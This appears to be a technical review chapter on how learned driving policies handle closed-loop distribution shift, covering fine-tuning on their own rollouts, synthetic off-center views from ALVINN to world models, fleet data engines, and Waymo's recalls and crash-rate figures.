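Da Col and colleagues further trained the planning part of LTFv6, a camera-based network, on human recordings of real driving scenes, rendered in the same simulator that they used for testing. Its average distance from the human's path over 3 seconds fell from 4.34 to 0.60 m, but its closed-loop score also fell, from 26.5 to 12.8. The same training raised VaVAM's closed-loop score from 3.9 to 25.2, which the researchers attribute to its getting used to rendered images and to the new scenes.

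Several methods therefore train on states that the network reaches by itself. They differ in who supplies the correct answer there.

### Copying its own guided runs

The cheapest source of answers is the network itself, with some help. Zhang (2025), in *Closed Loop Supervised Fine Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, reduced a planner's collisions by 25.7 percent by fine-tuning it on rollouts that stay near the recorded path. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, adapted the idea to networks that drive from camera images:

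1. Start a recorded scene in a simulator and sample 64 plans from the network at each step.
2. Carry out the plan closest to what the human did next.
3. If even that plan is more than 3 m away from the human's path, blend it gradually into the human's path.
4. Save the images and the executed plans as new demonstrations.
5. Fine-tune the network to reproduce those plans, with its vision layers frozen.

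In 920 unseen scenes, the average distance between incidents rose from 0.44 to 0.63 km, and the share of runs with a collision fell from 5.3 to 2.4 percent. Fine-tuning on the human recordings, rendered in the same simulator, gave an average distance of 0.50 km.

The method fails when the guidance is too weak. Without step 2 the distance was 0.48 km, and without step 3 it was 0.50 km, no better than the human recordings. A network that perfectly copied its own unguided plans would not change, so it would be performatively stable but no better. Strong guidance keeps the training runs close to the human's path, so they contain little data on larger deviations. A second round raised the distance to 0.66 km but also raised the collision rate from 2.4 to 4.2 percent.

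### Steering back to the recorded future

Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, let the vehicle drift and use the recording as the answer. They trained trajectory predictors, which receive positions and maps, as follows:

1. Predict the ego vehicle's next 6 seconds from a recorded state.
2. Move the vehicle along the first 2 seconds of the prediction closest to the human's path.
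3. Predict again from wherever it ends up, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion.
4. Penalize the distance between this new prediction and what the human did in the remaining time, then repeat.

On the nuScenes data, the new training made no difference to single predictions. When the vehicle made a new prediction every half second, the collision rate fell from 3.95 to 3.08 percent and the rate of departures from the road fell from 5.65 to 1.86 percent.

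Passing gradients between modules helps them fit each other, but the failure mode appears if the gradient also passes through the vehicle's movement in step 2. Training can then reduce the later error by changing the first prediction so that the vehicle ends up somewhere easy to predict from. Models trained this way had their lowest collision rate at the replanning interval used in training. When Yadav and colleagues blocked the gradient at the movement, the models also worked at shorter intervals. Their explanation, that training takes this shortcut, is a hypothesis, but it fits the results at all three training intervals they tried.

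The human driver's recorded trajectory can also be the wrong training target. For example, the human may have entered a gap in traffic 5 seconds into the recording. If the car being trained is 2 seconds behind and the gap has closed by the time it arrives, its training target still leads through the gap. Yadav and colleagues saw no sign of abrupt corrections, though their runs lasted only 6 seconds.

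### Rewards instead of answers

Reinforcement learning does not need a correct answer, only a score for what happened. Lim and colleagues used it in AlpaSim after imitation training:

1. The network drives and chooses one of its candidate paths twice a second.
2. Each choice earns a reward: (share of the route completed × alignment with the route) − a penalty for straying sideways − 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, which ends the run.
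3. A second network, the critic, learns how much reward to expect from each situation.
4. Training makes choices that beat the critic's estimate more likely, with a limit on the size of each update.
5. A further penalty keeps the network close to its imitation-trained version.

The training took 30,894 runs and about 34.5 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Lim and colleagues do not report how the network drove without this stage, so their paper does not show whether the stage improved its driving.

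Reinforcement learning fails when the reward leaves something out. Lim and colleagues warn that their planner can run red lights because the labels behind its scores ignore traffic lights. The violations they list for the reward do not include running a red light either. Yang and colleagues write that fixed rules often miss whether a lane change is natural or a driver yields at the right moment.

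Reinforcement learning also needs many runs. In a simulator without images, where both methods could finish, Da Col and colleagues compared it with learning from a teacher. To reach 95 percent of the teacher's score, reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million runs and learning from the teacher needed 6,800. At the speed at which their eight GPUs rendered 20-second scenes, the reinforcement learning runs would take more than three years and the others about 31 hours.

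Their method, OPTED, therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a small teacher that takes maps and vehicle positions as input instead of images. The camera network then drives in the rendered simulator, and from each state it reaches, the teacher drives for a few seconds to supply the target path. This is DAgger with a learned expert. In the table, "guided recovery" is the researchers' version of RoaD's step 3, since the rest of RoaD does not work for networks that output a single plan.

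| Further training | LTFv6 score | VaVAM score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Human recordings | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Guided recovery to the human's path | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Teacher's path from the network's own states | 41.8 | 37.1 |

The VaVAM scores in the last two rows varied by 2 to 4 points between training runs, so the gap for that network is less certain.

A better-scoring teacher can be harder for a student to imitate. Two teachers with a memory of earlier steps scored about 97, compared with 93 for the one without memory. But their students kept only 56 and 66 percent of their teacher's distance per infraction, while the memoryless teacher's student kept 90 percent. Part of the stronger teachers' behavior depended on information that the student did not have. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which also has an expert correct the network on its own runs, identifies a different weakness in its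 expert, which assumes that other road users will not react during the next moments.

### Adapting openpilot

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas and tested the parts one by one. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model used on real roads. It can keep its lane and follow the car ahead, but it does not take a route as input and cannot turn at junctions.

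The test used 433 reconstructed scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m from the route. Otherwise it scores up to 1, depending on progress. Among the models never trained in closed loop, departures from the road or route were 2.5 to 3.8 times as common as front collisions. The table gives the causes of zero scores.

| Model | Zero scores | Left road or route | Front collision | Other |
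|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 247 | 132 | 38 | 77 |
| After training on human recordings | 91 | 56 | 15 | 20 |
| After closed-loop training (Lao Siji) | 35 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| Lao Siji without the lead-vehicle limit | 103 | 19 | 76 | 8 |

The researchers corrected only the steering because it was the main problem. They froze the vision layers and trained about 5 percent of the parameters, including a new input for the route. In each of five rounds, the current policy drove once through every training scene, and the researchers kept the states up to its first serious error. They then retrained from the original openpilot weights on all the data collected so far.

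Most of these states became self-correction samples. For each, a program with access to the map calculated a smooth path that would return the car to the route within 2 to 3 seconds. The program gave no target path if the car was more than 5 m or 60 degrees off, or if the return would need too sharp a turn. A smaller group of samples had no target path, only a penalty for planning to pass within 0.3 m of a road edge or another road user. The penalty could bend the path but not shorten it, so the network could not reduce the penalty by braking.

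A hand-written rule sets the speed to the lowest of three limits: the planned speed, the speed that the coming curve allows, and the speed that is safe behind the vehicle ahead. The last limit depends on openpilot's original estimate of that vehicle's position and motion. The part of the network that produces this estimate stays frozen, but it reads features that the new training changes. The researchers therefore also trained the network to preserve the original estimate, which guards against errors that updating one module could cause in another module of the same network.

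The average score rose from 0.377 for openpilot to 0.766 after training on human recordings and to about 0.907 after the closed-loop rounds. Gao and colleagues then removed one component at a time. They trained each version three times and treat differences below 0.020 as noise.

| Change to the final system | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No self-correction samples | −0.117 |
| No human recordings seen from shifted positions | −0.063 |
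| No memory of the route at run time | −0.042 |
| No samples without a target path | −0.008 |
| No lead-vehicle limit | −0.150 |
| Speed taken from the network's plan | −0.116 |
| Plan sent straight to the controller (one run) | −0.122 |

The self-correction samples account for most of the gain from closed-loop training. The samples without a target path added no measurable gain here, although they added 0.111 in an earlier version without a map-based teacher. In another earlier version, directly imitating the human recordings of the training scenes reduced performance by 0.071, which supports the objection that a recorded future can be the wrong target for a car that has drifted.

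The speed rule matters as much as the training, but the last three rows of the table may overstate its effect. The network collected most of its own training states with the rule in place, so removing the rule also takes the car to speeds those states did not cover.

Closed-loop training did not change the number of scenes with front collisions, which stayed at 15. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the human's timing was known, the network was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. The other vehicles repeated their recorded motion and could not brake for a car that arrived early, so the test may count some collisions that real drivers would have avoided.

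The last training stage took about one GPU-hour, and the whole process took about 36, including the rollouts. An earlier version built with the same recipe came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge, which used private scenes. That ranking is stronger evidence than the results on the 433 scenes, because the researchers used those scenes to choose their design. The network also improved in two simulators it was not tuned on, from 0.182 to 0.460 in HUGSIM and from 11.2 to 49.4 in Odyssey. However, some of the Odyssey routes share recordings with its training data.

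### Modular and end-to-end systems on the same test

Gao and colleagues also ran py123d_garage, another end-to-end network trained in AlpaSim. With each network's plan sent straight to the controller, Lao Siji scored 0.785 and py123d_garage 0.774, a difference well within the noise. Under the speed rule without the lead-vehicle limit, they again scored about the same, at 0.763 and 0.756. Adding the limit raised Lao Siji's score to 0.908, but the researchers could not apply it to py123d_garage, which has no output for the vehicle ahead. This is the most direct measurement of how much a readable interface helps, although it covers one interface in one simulator.

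Da Col and colleagues ran the same test on camera networks and a planner with perfect perception. The planner, which served as the teacher for two of the networks, scored 64.8, and its students scored 41.8 and 37.1. Alpamayo 1.5, a much larger end-to-end model that is too slow to run in real time, scored 55.2. A real modular system would have to detect the vehicles that the teacher is given, so it would probably score lower than the teacher, by an unknown amount.

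None of these studies ran a complete modular system, with its own camera perception, against an end-to-end network in the same scenes. A fair comparison would also give both the same closed-loop training, which can matter more than the architecture. UniAD, which has explicit perception and prediction stages inside a jointly trained network, scored only 0.119 on Gao and colleagues' test. It had never trained in the simulator, and neither had the other three published planners that failed in at least half of the scenes.

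## Road vehicles trained on synthetic off-center views

The developers of openpilot, the driver-assistance model that Lao Siji started from, have long dealt with drift by altering images from a human's drive to show the road from places the human never reached, and pairing each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back. The method predates openpilot. Test vehicles have used it since about 1990, first with simple image shifts and more recently with learned simulators.

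### Fourteen extra images from one

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (*ALVINN*, 1988) trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn scenes that showed the road from many positions and angles, including off-center views. The van then followed a 400 m path through woods at half a meter per second. Drawing the scenes took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle curves performed poorly on a sharp one.

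Pomerleau then let the network learn from live camera images and the human's steering while the human drove. A good driver stays near the center of the road, so this training contains no examples of returning to it. Pomerleau first considered having the driver swerve on purpose but judged it impractical (*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, 1992). Someone would have to switch learning off whenever the van left the center and on again for the return, or the network would also learn to swerve off the road. The driver would also have to swerve in many kinds of surroundings, which would be slow, and dangerous in traffic.

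Software produced the off-center views instead. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes the procedure:

1. Take a camera image and reduce it to 30 × 32 pixels.
2. Shift it 7 times to the left and 7 times to the right, in steps of 0.25 m, moving nearby parts of the road further than distant ones. This gives 14 extra images.
3. Correct the human's steering direction for each shifted image.
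4. Put the 15 images into a buffer of 200 examples. They replace the 10 examples on which the network makes the smallest errors and 5 others chosen at random.
5. Train once on the whole buffer, then take the next image.

The buffer keeps the network from forgetting how to steer through curves during a long straight stretch. The random replacements remove examples of brief human steering errors, which would otherwise stay in the buffer because the network could never fit them.

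The network needed about 50 rounds of training, which took five minutes with a human driving at 4 miles per hour. It learned from about 50 camera images taken along half a kilometer of road. Afterwards it drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road where it had not trained.

A 1990 version, described in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, also rotated the images, using random shifts of up to 1.25 m and rotations of up to 6 degrees. The rotation range includes the 4-degree heading errors that made recent driving models fail turns in simulation.

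To correct the steering, the software assumed that the human was heading for a point l meters ahead, where l is the distance the van covers in 2 to 3 seconds. It then calculated the arc from the shifted position to the same point. If driving straight on would miss the point by d meters, the arc's radius is

r = (l² + d²)/(2d)

Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* compares this rule with measurements of people driving at 50 km/h, who responded to a 1 m displacement with arcs of 511 to 1,194 m radius. The rule gives 500 to 600 m, so it corrects about as sharply as the drivers in that study who turned most sharply.

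### Steering by the smear

Shifting an image leaves an empty strip at one edge, because the camera never recorded that part of the road. Pomerleau's first method filled the strip with the nearest recorded pixels, which smeared the painted lane line sideways. A larger shift produced a longer smear and required a stronger correction, so the network learned to steer by the length of the smear and drove poorly on the road, where there was no smear.

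The second method extended the line along the direction of the road. On 100 real test images, the average steering error fell from 3.5 to 2.2 steps on the network's 30-step steering scale. The flaw in the first method would have been hard to find by testing on shifted images, because the smear indicates the correct steering in all of them.

Shifting a camera image changes only the van's apparent position in the recorded scene, so it can't add situations missing from the training run. One network learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch on its right. When the van drove back the other way, the ditch was on its left, and the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. A four-minute training run also contained few passing cars. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, added modeled examples of such rare scenes to the training data.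 A network trained over two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

### Two seconds back to the center

Nvidia revived the method in 2016 for PilotNet, originally called DAVE-2. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, mounted three cameras side by side behind the windshield. The left and right cameras supplied real off-center views. Software simulated all other shifts, and all rotations, by transforming the image from the nearest camera. The size of each change was random, with a standard deviation twice what the researchers had measured for human drivers. The label for each altered image was the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading within two seconds.

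Suppose the image shows the road from 1 m off-center and the car is moving at 20 m/s. Two seconds leave 40 m for the recovery. The simplest path consists of two equal arcs in opposite directions, each 20 m long and each moving the car half a meter sideways. A gentle arc with curvature c moves the car sideways by about c × length²/2, so

0.5 = c × 20²/2, which gives c = 0.0025 per meter

This is a radius of 400 m and a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², which passengers would notice but not mind.

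The label contains only the start of the first arc. PilotNet issued 30 commands per second, and each one began a new two-second recovery, so the car would never reach the second arc as planned. It would still be about 0.3 m off-center after 40 m but within 2 cm of the center after 80 m.

The correct label also depends on speed. At 10 m/s the car has only 20 m to recover, and the same calculation gives a radius of 100 m. PilotNet received a single image and no speed, so its output could distinguish the two cases only through cues such as the type of road.

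### Counting the 98 percent

Bojarski and colleagues trained the network on less than 100 hours of human driving and tested it first in a simulator built from about three hours of recorded video. The simulator moved a virtual car according to the network's commands and transformed the next recorded image to match the car's position. Whenever the car was more than 1 m off-center, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention. The researchers assumed that each intervention would take a human six seconds, so 10 interventions in 600 seconds count as 90 percent autonomy.

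The road tests measured the share of time the network steered. On a typical drive from Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands, this was about 98 percent, excluding lane changes and turns from one road onto another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, 98 percent would mean one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway without a takeover.

The road test is stronger evidence than the simulation, although it covers few miles. The simulator used the same image transformation as the training, so a network that had learned to steer by a flaw in the transformation, as ALVINN did with the smear, would have passed. Real camera images don't contain that flaw. Neither test included a network trained without the altered images, so the paper does not measure how much they helped.

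### What a shifted image leaves out

PilotNet's transformation treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. If a camera 1.5 m above the road moves 1 m sideways, a parked car 10 m ahead should shift by about 6 degrees in the image. The transformation shifts the car's tires by 6 degrees, a point halfway up its side by 3 degrees, and a roof at camera height not at all. The car therefore appears to lean, and larger shifts make it lean more. Bojarski and colleagues report that such distortions caused no big problem for lane following. A network that had to judge the gap to a parked car would have more trouble.

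A depth map, which estimates the distance to each point in an image, can correct the lean. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) from comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, use what they call a reprojective simulator, which uses depth maps to place each pixel at its estimated position in space and then draws the scene from the new viewpoint. Errors in the depth map still distort the image, and software has to invent whatever was hidden from the original camera. Lighting is also wrong, most visibly at night, because reflections depend on the viewing angle.

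These faults grow with distance from the recorded position, so Goff and colleagues typically keep the simulated car within 4 m of it. That range covers most steering errors but not speed errors, because a car that drives 2 m/s faster than the human did is 4 m ahead of the recording after two seconds.

Other road users also only repeat their recorded motion, so a neighboring driver doesn't react if the policy swerves towards them, even if the depth map is accurate.

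### Reprojection against a world model

Goff and colleagues compared reprojection with a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from past images and the car's next position. They trained the world model on up to 400,000 one-minute driving clips. Because it receives a position rather than a steering command, engineers can vary the simulated car's steering delay or the wind without retraining it.

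The world model also receives one second of the real recording from a few seconds later, a technique called future anchoring. The images it generates lead towards that recorded future. A second output, the plan model, gives the path from the car's current position to the same future, which supplies the correct action for the policy to learn. Without the anchor, the plan model did not steer back from bad positions. The method is DAgger with a learned expert, as in OPTED.

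The anchor can change more than the car's path. In one example from Goff and colleagues, the generated traffic light turns green, matching the recorded future. This is harmless for a policy that only steers, but one that learned its speed in such scenes might learn to keep driving towards red lights.

The researchers trained three policies that differed only in training method and tested them in MetaDrive, a separate simulator with computer-drawn scenes. Each test started the car at a small offset. The last two rows show how much drivers used the two policies that the company released in openpilot.

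| Measure | Recordings only | Reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles in its lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Share of driving time switched on | not reported | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance switched on | not reported | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policy trained only on recordings had the lowest error on recordings but failed most of the driving tests. This is strong evidence for training a policy on the states it reaches by its own driving, because the tests used a different simulator from training, so the other two policies could not have passed by exploiting faults in their training images. However, the tests covered only steering and did not show that the world model is better than reprojection. Goff and colleagues expect the world model to improve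 with more data and computing power.

The road figures come from about two months of driving by 500 users, with 47,047 trips for the reprojection policy and 40,026 for the world-model policy. Both policies controlled only the steering, and conventional adaptive cruise control set the speed. Drivers must supervise openpilot and often take over, so the company measured use instead of takeovers. People found both policies useful enough to keep them switched on for about half their distance. The figures don't show which policy is safer, and the small difference in use could be due to different trips.

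### Longer simulations and new cars

World models had grown considerably by late 2026. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a report by the carmaker XPeng, describes one that generates seven matching camera views and lets engineers specify the other vehicles, traffic lights and road markings. It can simulate a neighboring car braking, but someone has to specify that behavior.

XPeng's engineers trained a world model on off-center views without real images of them. They reconstructed recorded locations in 3D and rendered each from a path the recording car had not taken. The model received these renderings as a reference and had to produce the real video from the recorded path, so it learned to turn a view from one path into a view from another. The engineers built about a million pairs of renderings and real videos.

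The simulator has its own closed-loop distribution shift, because it generates each image from its earlier ones and a small fault in one can affect the next. The engineers trained the world model on sequences it had generated itself, just as others train driving policies on their own rollouts. Goff and colleagues dealt with the same problem by adding noise to past images during training. XPeng's simulations can run for more than 30 seconds, but the model can still lose track of parts of the scene that were hidden for a long time or that the car has left far behind.

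XPeng uses the model to test and train driving policies. Its road testers noticed improvements in the trained policies, but the company has published no road measurements, so the evidence that the method works in real cars is still stronger for openpilot.

Correcting some errors may not require generating new images. Zhu and colleagues compared their speed correction, which keeps the recorded images and updates only the planner's speed input, with a version that used a world model to generate a new image after every move.

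| Training after imitation | Successful events | Computing time per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded images, updated speed | 95.2% | 0.9 s |
| Generated images, updated speed | 93.0% | 17 s |

The difference in success is only about 6 of 270 events across three training runs, even though the version with generated images trained in the same simulator used for testing, which should have given it an advantage. Reusing the recorded images works because a car stays close to its recorded path for a few seconds. It would not help a car that had drifted a meter sideways, since the recorded image would still show it in the center.

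Synthetic views also helped fit the planner to the new car's cameras. When the researchers redrew each image as the planner's original camera would have recorded it, the planner's score on recordings rose from 0.623 to 0.691 without retraining. Further training on human driving exposed another shortcut. The planner slowed down in response to the car's current acceleration instead of the scene ahead, because that input shows whether the human has begun to brake. The researchers set the acceleration to zero in half of the training examples and added noise to it in the rest.

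The adapted planner was not tested in a car on the road. Its closed-loop tests ran in a world model and lasted four seconds, a length the researchers chose to keep the generated images undistorted.

### How far to trust a generated view

An error in a generated image is most dangerous when it depends on how far the car has strayed, because the network can then learn to steer by the error instead of the road. ALVINN's smear was an error of this kind, and Goff and colleagues found that their policies relied on reprojection errors in the same way. To prevent this, they added noise to the output of the policy's vision network during training, which limits the output to about 700 bits of information per image. The limit leaves less room for subtle traces of the simulator, but it may also remove small details that matter for driving.

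A simulator can also learn to exploit the model that checks it. XPeng's engineers rewarded their world model for generating video from which a second network could recover the car motion they had specified. With this reward alone, the world model learned to raise its score without a matching improvement in the video, so the engineers added a reward for visual quality.

Generated views can also show the car moved by the wrong distance. Goff and colleagues set their world model to move the car 0.5 m sideways and used another network to measure the movement in the images. The average over 1,500 runs was less than 0.5 m. The measuring network has errors of its own, averaging 0.16 m for the position of lane lines in real images. Averaging over many runs reduces its random errors but not any consistent bias.

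Suppose engineers train the lane car's detector on generated views that show only half of each specified offset, but label them with the full offset. The detector then reports twice the true offset, so a gain of 0.8 acts like 1.6, and the car overshoots the center at every correction before it settles. If the views showed less than 40 percent of the offset, the effective gain would exceed 2 and the swings would grow until the car left its lane. The effect could be smaller in Openpilot, because its labels come from a plan model that receives both the images and the specified positions.

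XPeng measures more directly how far generated video can be trusted, by running a driving policy on generated and real video of the same scene and comparing the planned paths. The average distance between the endpoints was 20.9 percent smaller with the new world model than with the previous one, but the report does not give the distance itself. Reviewers also judged how faithfully each version reproduced known driving failures. The new version did better in 19 percent of cases, about the same in 77.4 percent and worse in 3.6 percent. These comparisons show that the simulator improved, but they don't measure how often it reproduces a failure correctly.

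Comparing paths also requires real video, which exists only where a car has driven, while the views that matter most for training come from other positions. PilotNet's side cameras could partly solve this. Engineers can shift the center image to the left camera's position, run the policy on both the shifted image and the left camera's real image, and compare the steering commands. A second drive along the same road, half a meter to one side, would extend the test to larger offsets, though other traffic would have changed. Engineers would have to repeat the test after every simulator update, because each update changes the policy's training data even if nobody has changed the policy itself.

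## Field evidence from fleets that retrain on their own failures

Synthetic views let engineers train a network on situations before a car encounters them. A company with thousands of cars on the road can also wait for some of them to get into trouble and then train on the recordings. Engineers call this cycle a data engine.

### From a trigger to a new release

A typical data engine works as follows:

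1. A trigger fires. This is a condition that marks a few seconds of driving as worth keeping, such as a human driver taking over, a detected object that flickers in and out between frames, or a disagreement between the driving system and a second model that runs silently beside it.
2. The car uploads the recording from around that moment.
3. People or larger models label it. They can use what happened afterwards, for example when the flickering object turns out to be a truck.
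4. Engineers add the clip to the training data and retrain the model.
5. They test the new model on recordings and in simulation, then deploy it. The triggers now collect the new model's failures.

In *AIDE*, Liang, Su and colleagues (2024) cite Tesla's Autonomy Day presentation as an industrial example and note that companies often keep such systems secret. Waymo has published an outline of its own system. A model called the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving, and software generates a better alternative for each event as training data. Waymo then tests the retrained version in simulation, uses the Critic to check the fixes, and deploys the version once it passes a safety review.

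Liang and colleagues built a data engine that largely automates the work of improving an object detector. One model describes each image, and the system checks the description for objects the detector missed. It then finds similar images in the logs, labels them automatically and retrains the detector. To verify the result, the system tests the detector on images that match a language model's descriptions of varied scenes with the new object. Average precision on new object categories reached 12.0 out of 100, compared with 9.7 for OWL-v2, a general detector that finds objects from text descriptions. It rose to 14.2 after verification. The gains were measured on recorded images, so they don't show whether a car with the updated detector would drive better.

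### Where the cycle departs from DAgger

Retraining on a fleet's own failures resembles DAgger because the training examples come from states the system itself reached. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, but it now has far more driverless miles than miles of recorded human driving.

DAgger has an expert label every state the policy reached, whereas a data engine adds only clips that fire a trigger to its training data, so the triggers partly determine what the next model learns. Each release also drives differently from the one whose failures trained it, and no theorem guarantees that this cycle converges for deep networks.

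Silent testing, also called shadow mode, lets engineers try a new model on the road without endangering passengers, because the model never controls the car. The recordings are therefore logged data from a car that another model was driving. Suppose the lane car drives with a gain of 0.8 while a controller with a gain of 0.5 runs silently. The car settles at 0.375 m, where the active correction is 0.30 m and the silent one is 0.19 m. Engineers would see a steady disagreement of 0.11 m and a car that stays in its lane, but not that the silent controller would have taken the car across the lane line by step 11.

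### Failures that fire no trigger

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 failures in a month. The triggers catch 300 of them, and retraining fixes 250 of those. If the fleet drives the same distance the next month and nothing else changes, the counts are:

| | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that fire a trigger | 300 | 50 | −83% |
| Failures that fire no trigger | 700 | 700 | 0% |
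| All failures | 1,000 | 750 | −25% |

A dashboard that counted triggers would overstate the improvement by a factor of more than three. Retraining can also cause negative flips, which are failures in cases the old model handled correctly. If it introduced more than 250 new failures that fired no trigger, the fleet would fail more often than before, even though the trigger count would still fall by 83 percent.

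Engineers can estimate how many failures the triggers miss by reviewing a random sample of driving. In the example, a random tenth of the first month's driving would contain about 100 failures, 30 of which had fired a trigger. The triggers therefore catch about 30 percent of failures, and the month's total is about 1,000. A random tenth of the second month's driving would contain about 75 failures, only 5 of which had fired a trigger. This estimate is still imprecise, because a drop from 100 to 75 is barely larger than chance could produce.

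The check also fails if the reviewer misses the same events that the triggers miss. Waymo warns that without a strong Critic, its driving model risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo built the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three could miss a situation that this model misreads. Waymo also uses complaints from riders and residents, which do not have this weakness.

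Scoring clips by their expected training value adds another filter. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, summarize common practice in one formula:

value = w₁ × risk + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × rarity

Engineers choose the weights w. Risk comes from physical measurements, uncertainty from the model itself, and rarity from the distance to the existing training data. A clip in which the model is confidently wrong in a familiar place, with nobody nearby, scores low on all three. According to the survey, these values change whenever the model changes, so engineers have to score the clips again. The survey also recommends recording which data went into each model version, so that engineers can trace a drop in performance to particular clips.

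### A new forecaster and a stopped school bus

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a safety defect filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the clearest field case of a module update that made a neighboring module fail.

Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In a software release dated August 20, 2025, Waymo changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature is older than the release, but Waymo reports that this behavior appeared only with the release.

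| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| September 22 | First known failure, which Waymo finds by monitoring the fleet |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the cause |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs a fix on all 3,067 vehicles |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The fix stopped the feature from overriding the duty to wait for the bus. The filing does not mention a return to the old prediction method, so the repair may have changed only the neighboring module.

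Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant software updates. The August release presumably met them, so the case shows that a fault of this kind can pass a demanding review. The case is weaker evidence of closed-loop shift. The car could fail only after stopping for the bus, but earlier releases also stopped for buses, so running both releases on recordings of those earlier stops might have exposed the fault without any feedback.

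### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. Three sets of restrictions on freeway driving followed in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first two.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learns of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25.

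The fix did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. On November 10, a car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways over "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. As of November 30, the remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

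The recalls differ in how much software they cover:

| Recall | Vehicles | Failure | Software covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Releases from August 20 until the November 5 fix |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into standing water on faster roads | Everything before operational changes on April 20, 2026 |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | March 2022 to May 2026 |
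| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems |

Only the school-bus recall identifies a specific software release. The flood recall came after an unoccupied car encountered an impassable stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Water on the road is a distribution shift that originates outside the system. Waymo first responded with weather restrictions and map updates, which NHTSA (2026) acknowledged as an interim remedy.

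Road crews closed the lanes in the freeway cases, but Waymo exposed its fleet to many more closures by offering freeway trips. The May events come closest to closed-loop shift. Waymo attributes them to software that put avoiding other freeway hazards first, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. If a car swerved around one hazard into a closed lane, its own maneuver produced the unfamiliar view. But Waymo does not specify whether planning, perception, or both were at fault, or report whether perception worked worse inside the closed lanes. Part of the June remedy addresses the states that follow a mistake, since the cars now slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

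The record also doesn't include the reason the failures returned. The June software may have fixed how the cars handled the closures Waymo knew about but not others, as in the trigger example. A later release may have undone part of the fix, or the cars may have driven more freeway miles. Without the number of freeway miles driven before and after June, nobody outside the company can calculate whether the failure rate fell.

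These failures also come in clusters: five cars failed on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. The 13 entries in April and May are therefore closer to three independent events, and a long period without failures may only mean that the fleet's routes had no such closure.

### What crash rates can separate

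Waymo publishes crash rates for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, along with the data needed to reproduce them. It compares these rates with those of human drivers on the same types of road and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
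| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human injury rate includes a correction for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the first difference would still be about 74 percent. These totals are the best evidence that a system with learned modules can drive safely despite the feedback, because they include every compounded error and every real reaction by other road users. But they cover only one company and leave out freeways.

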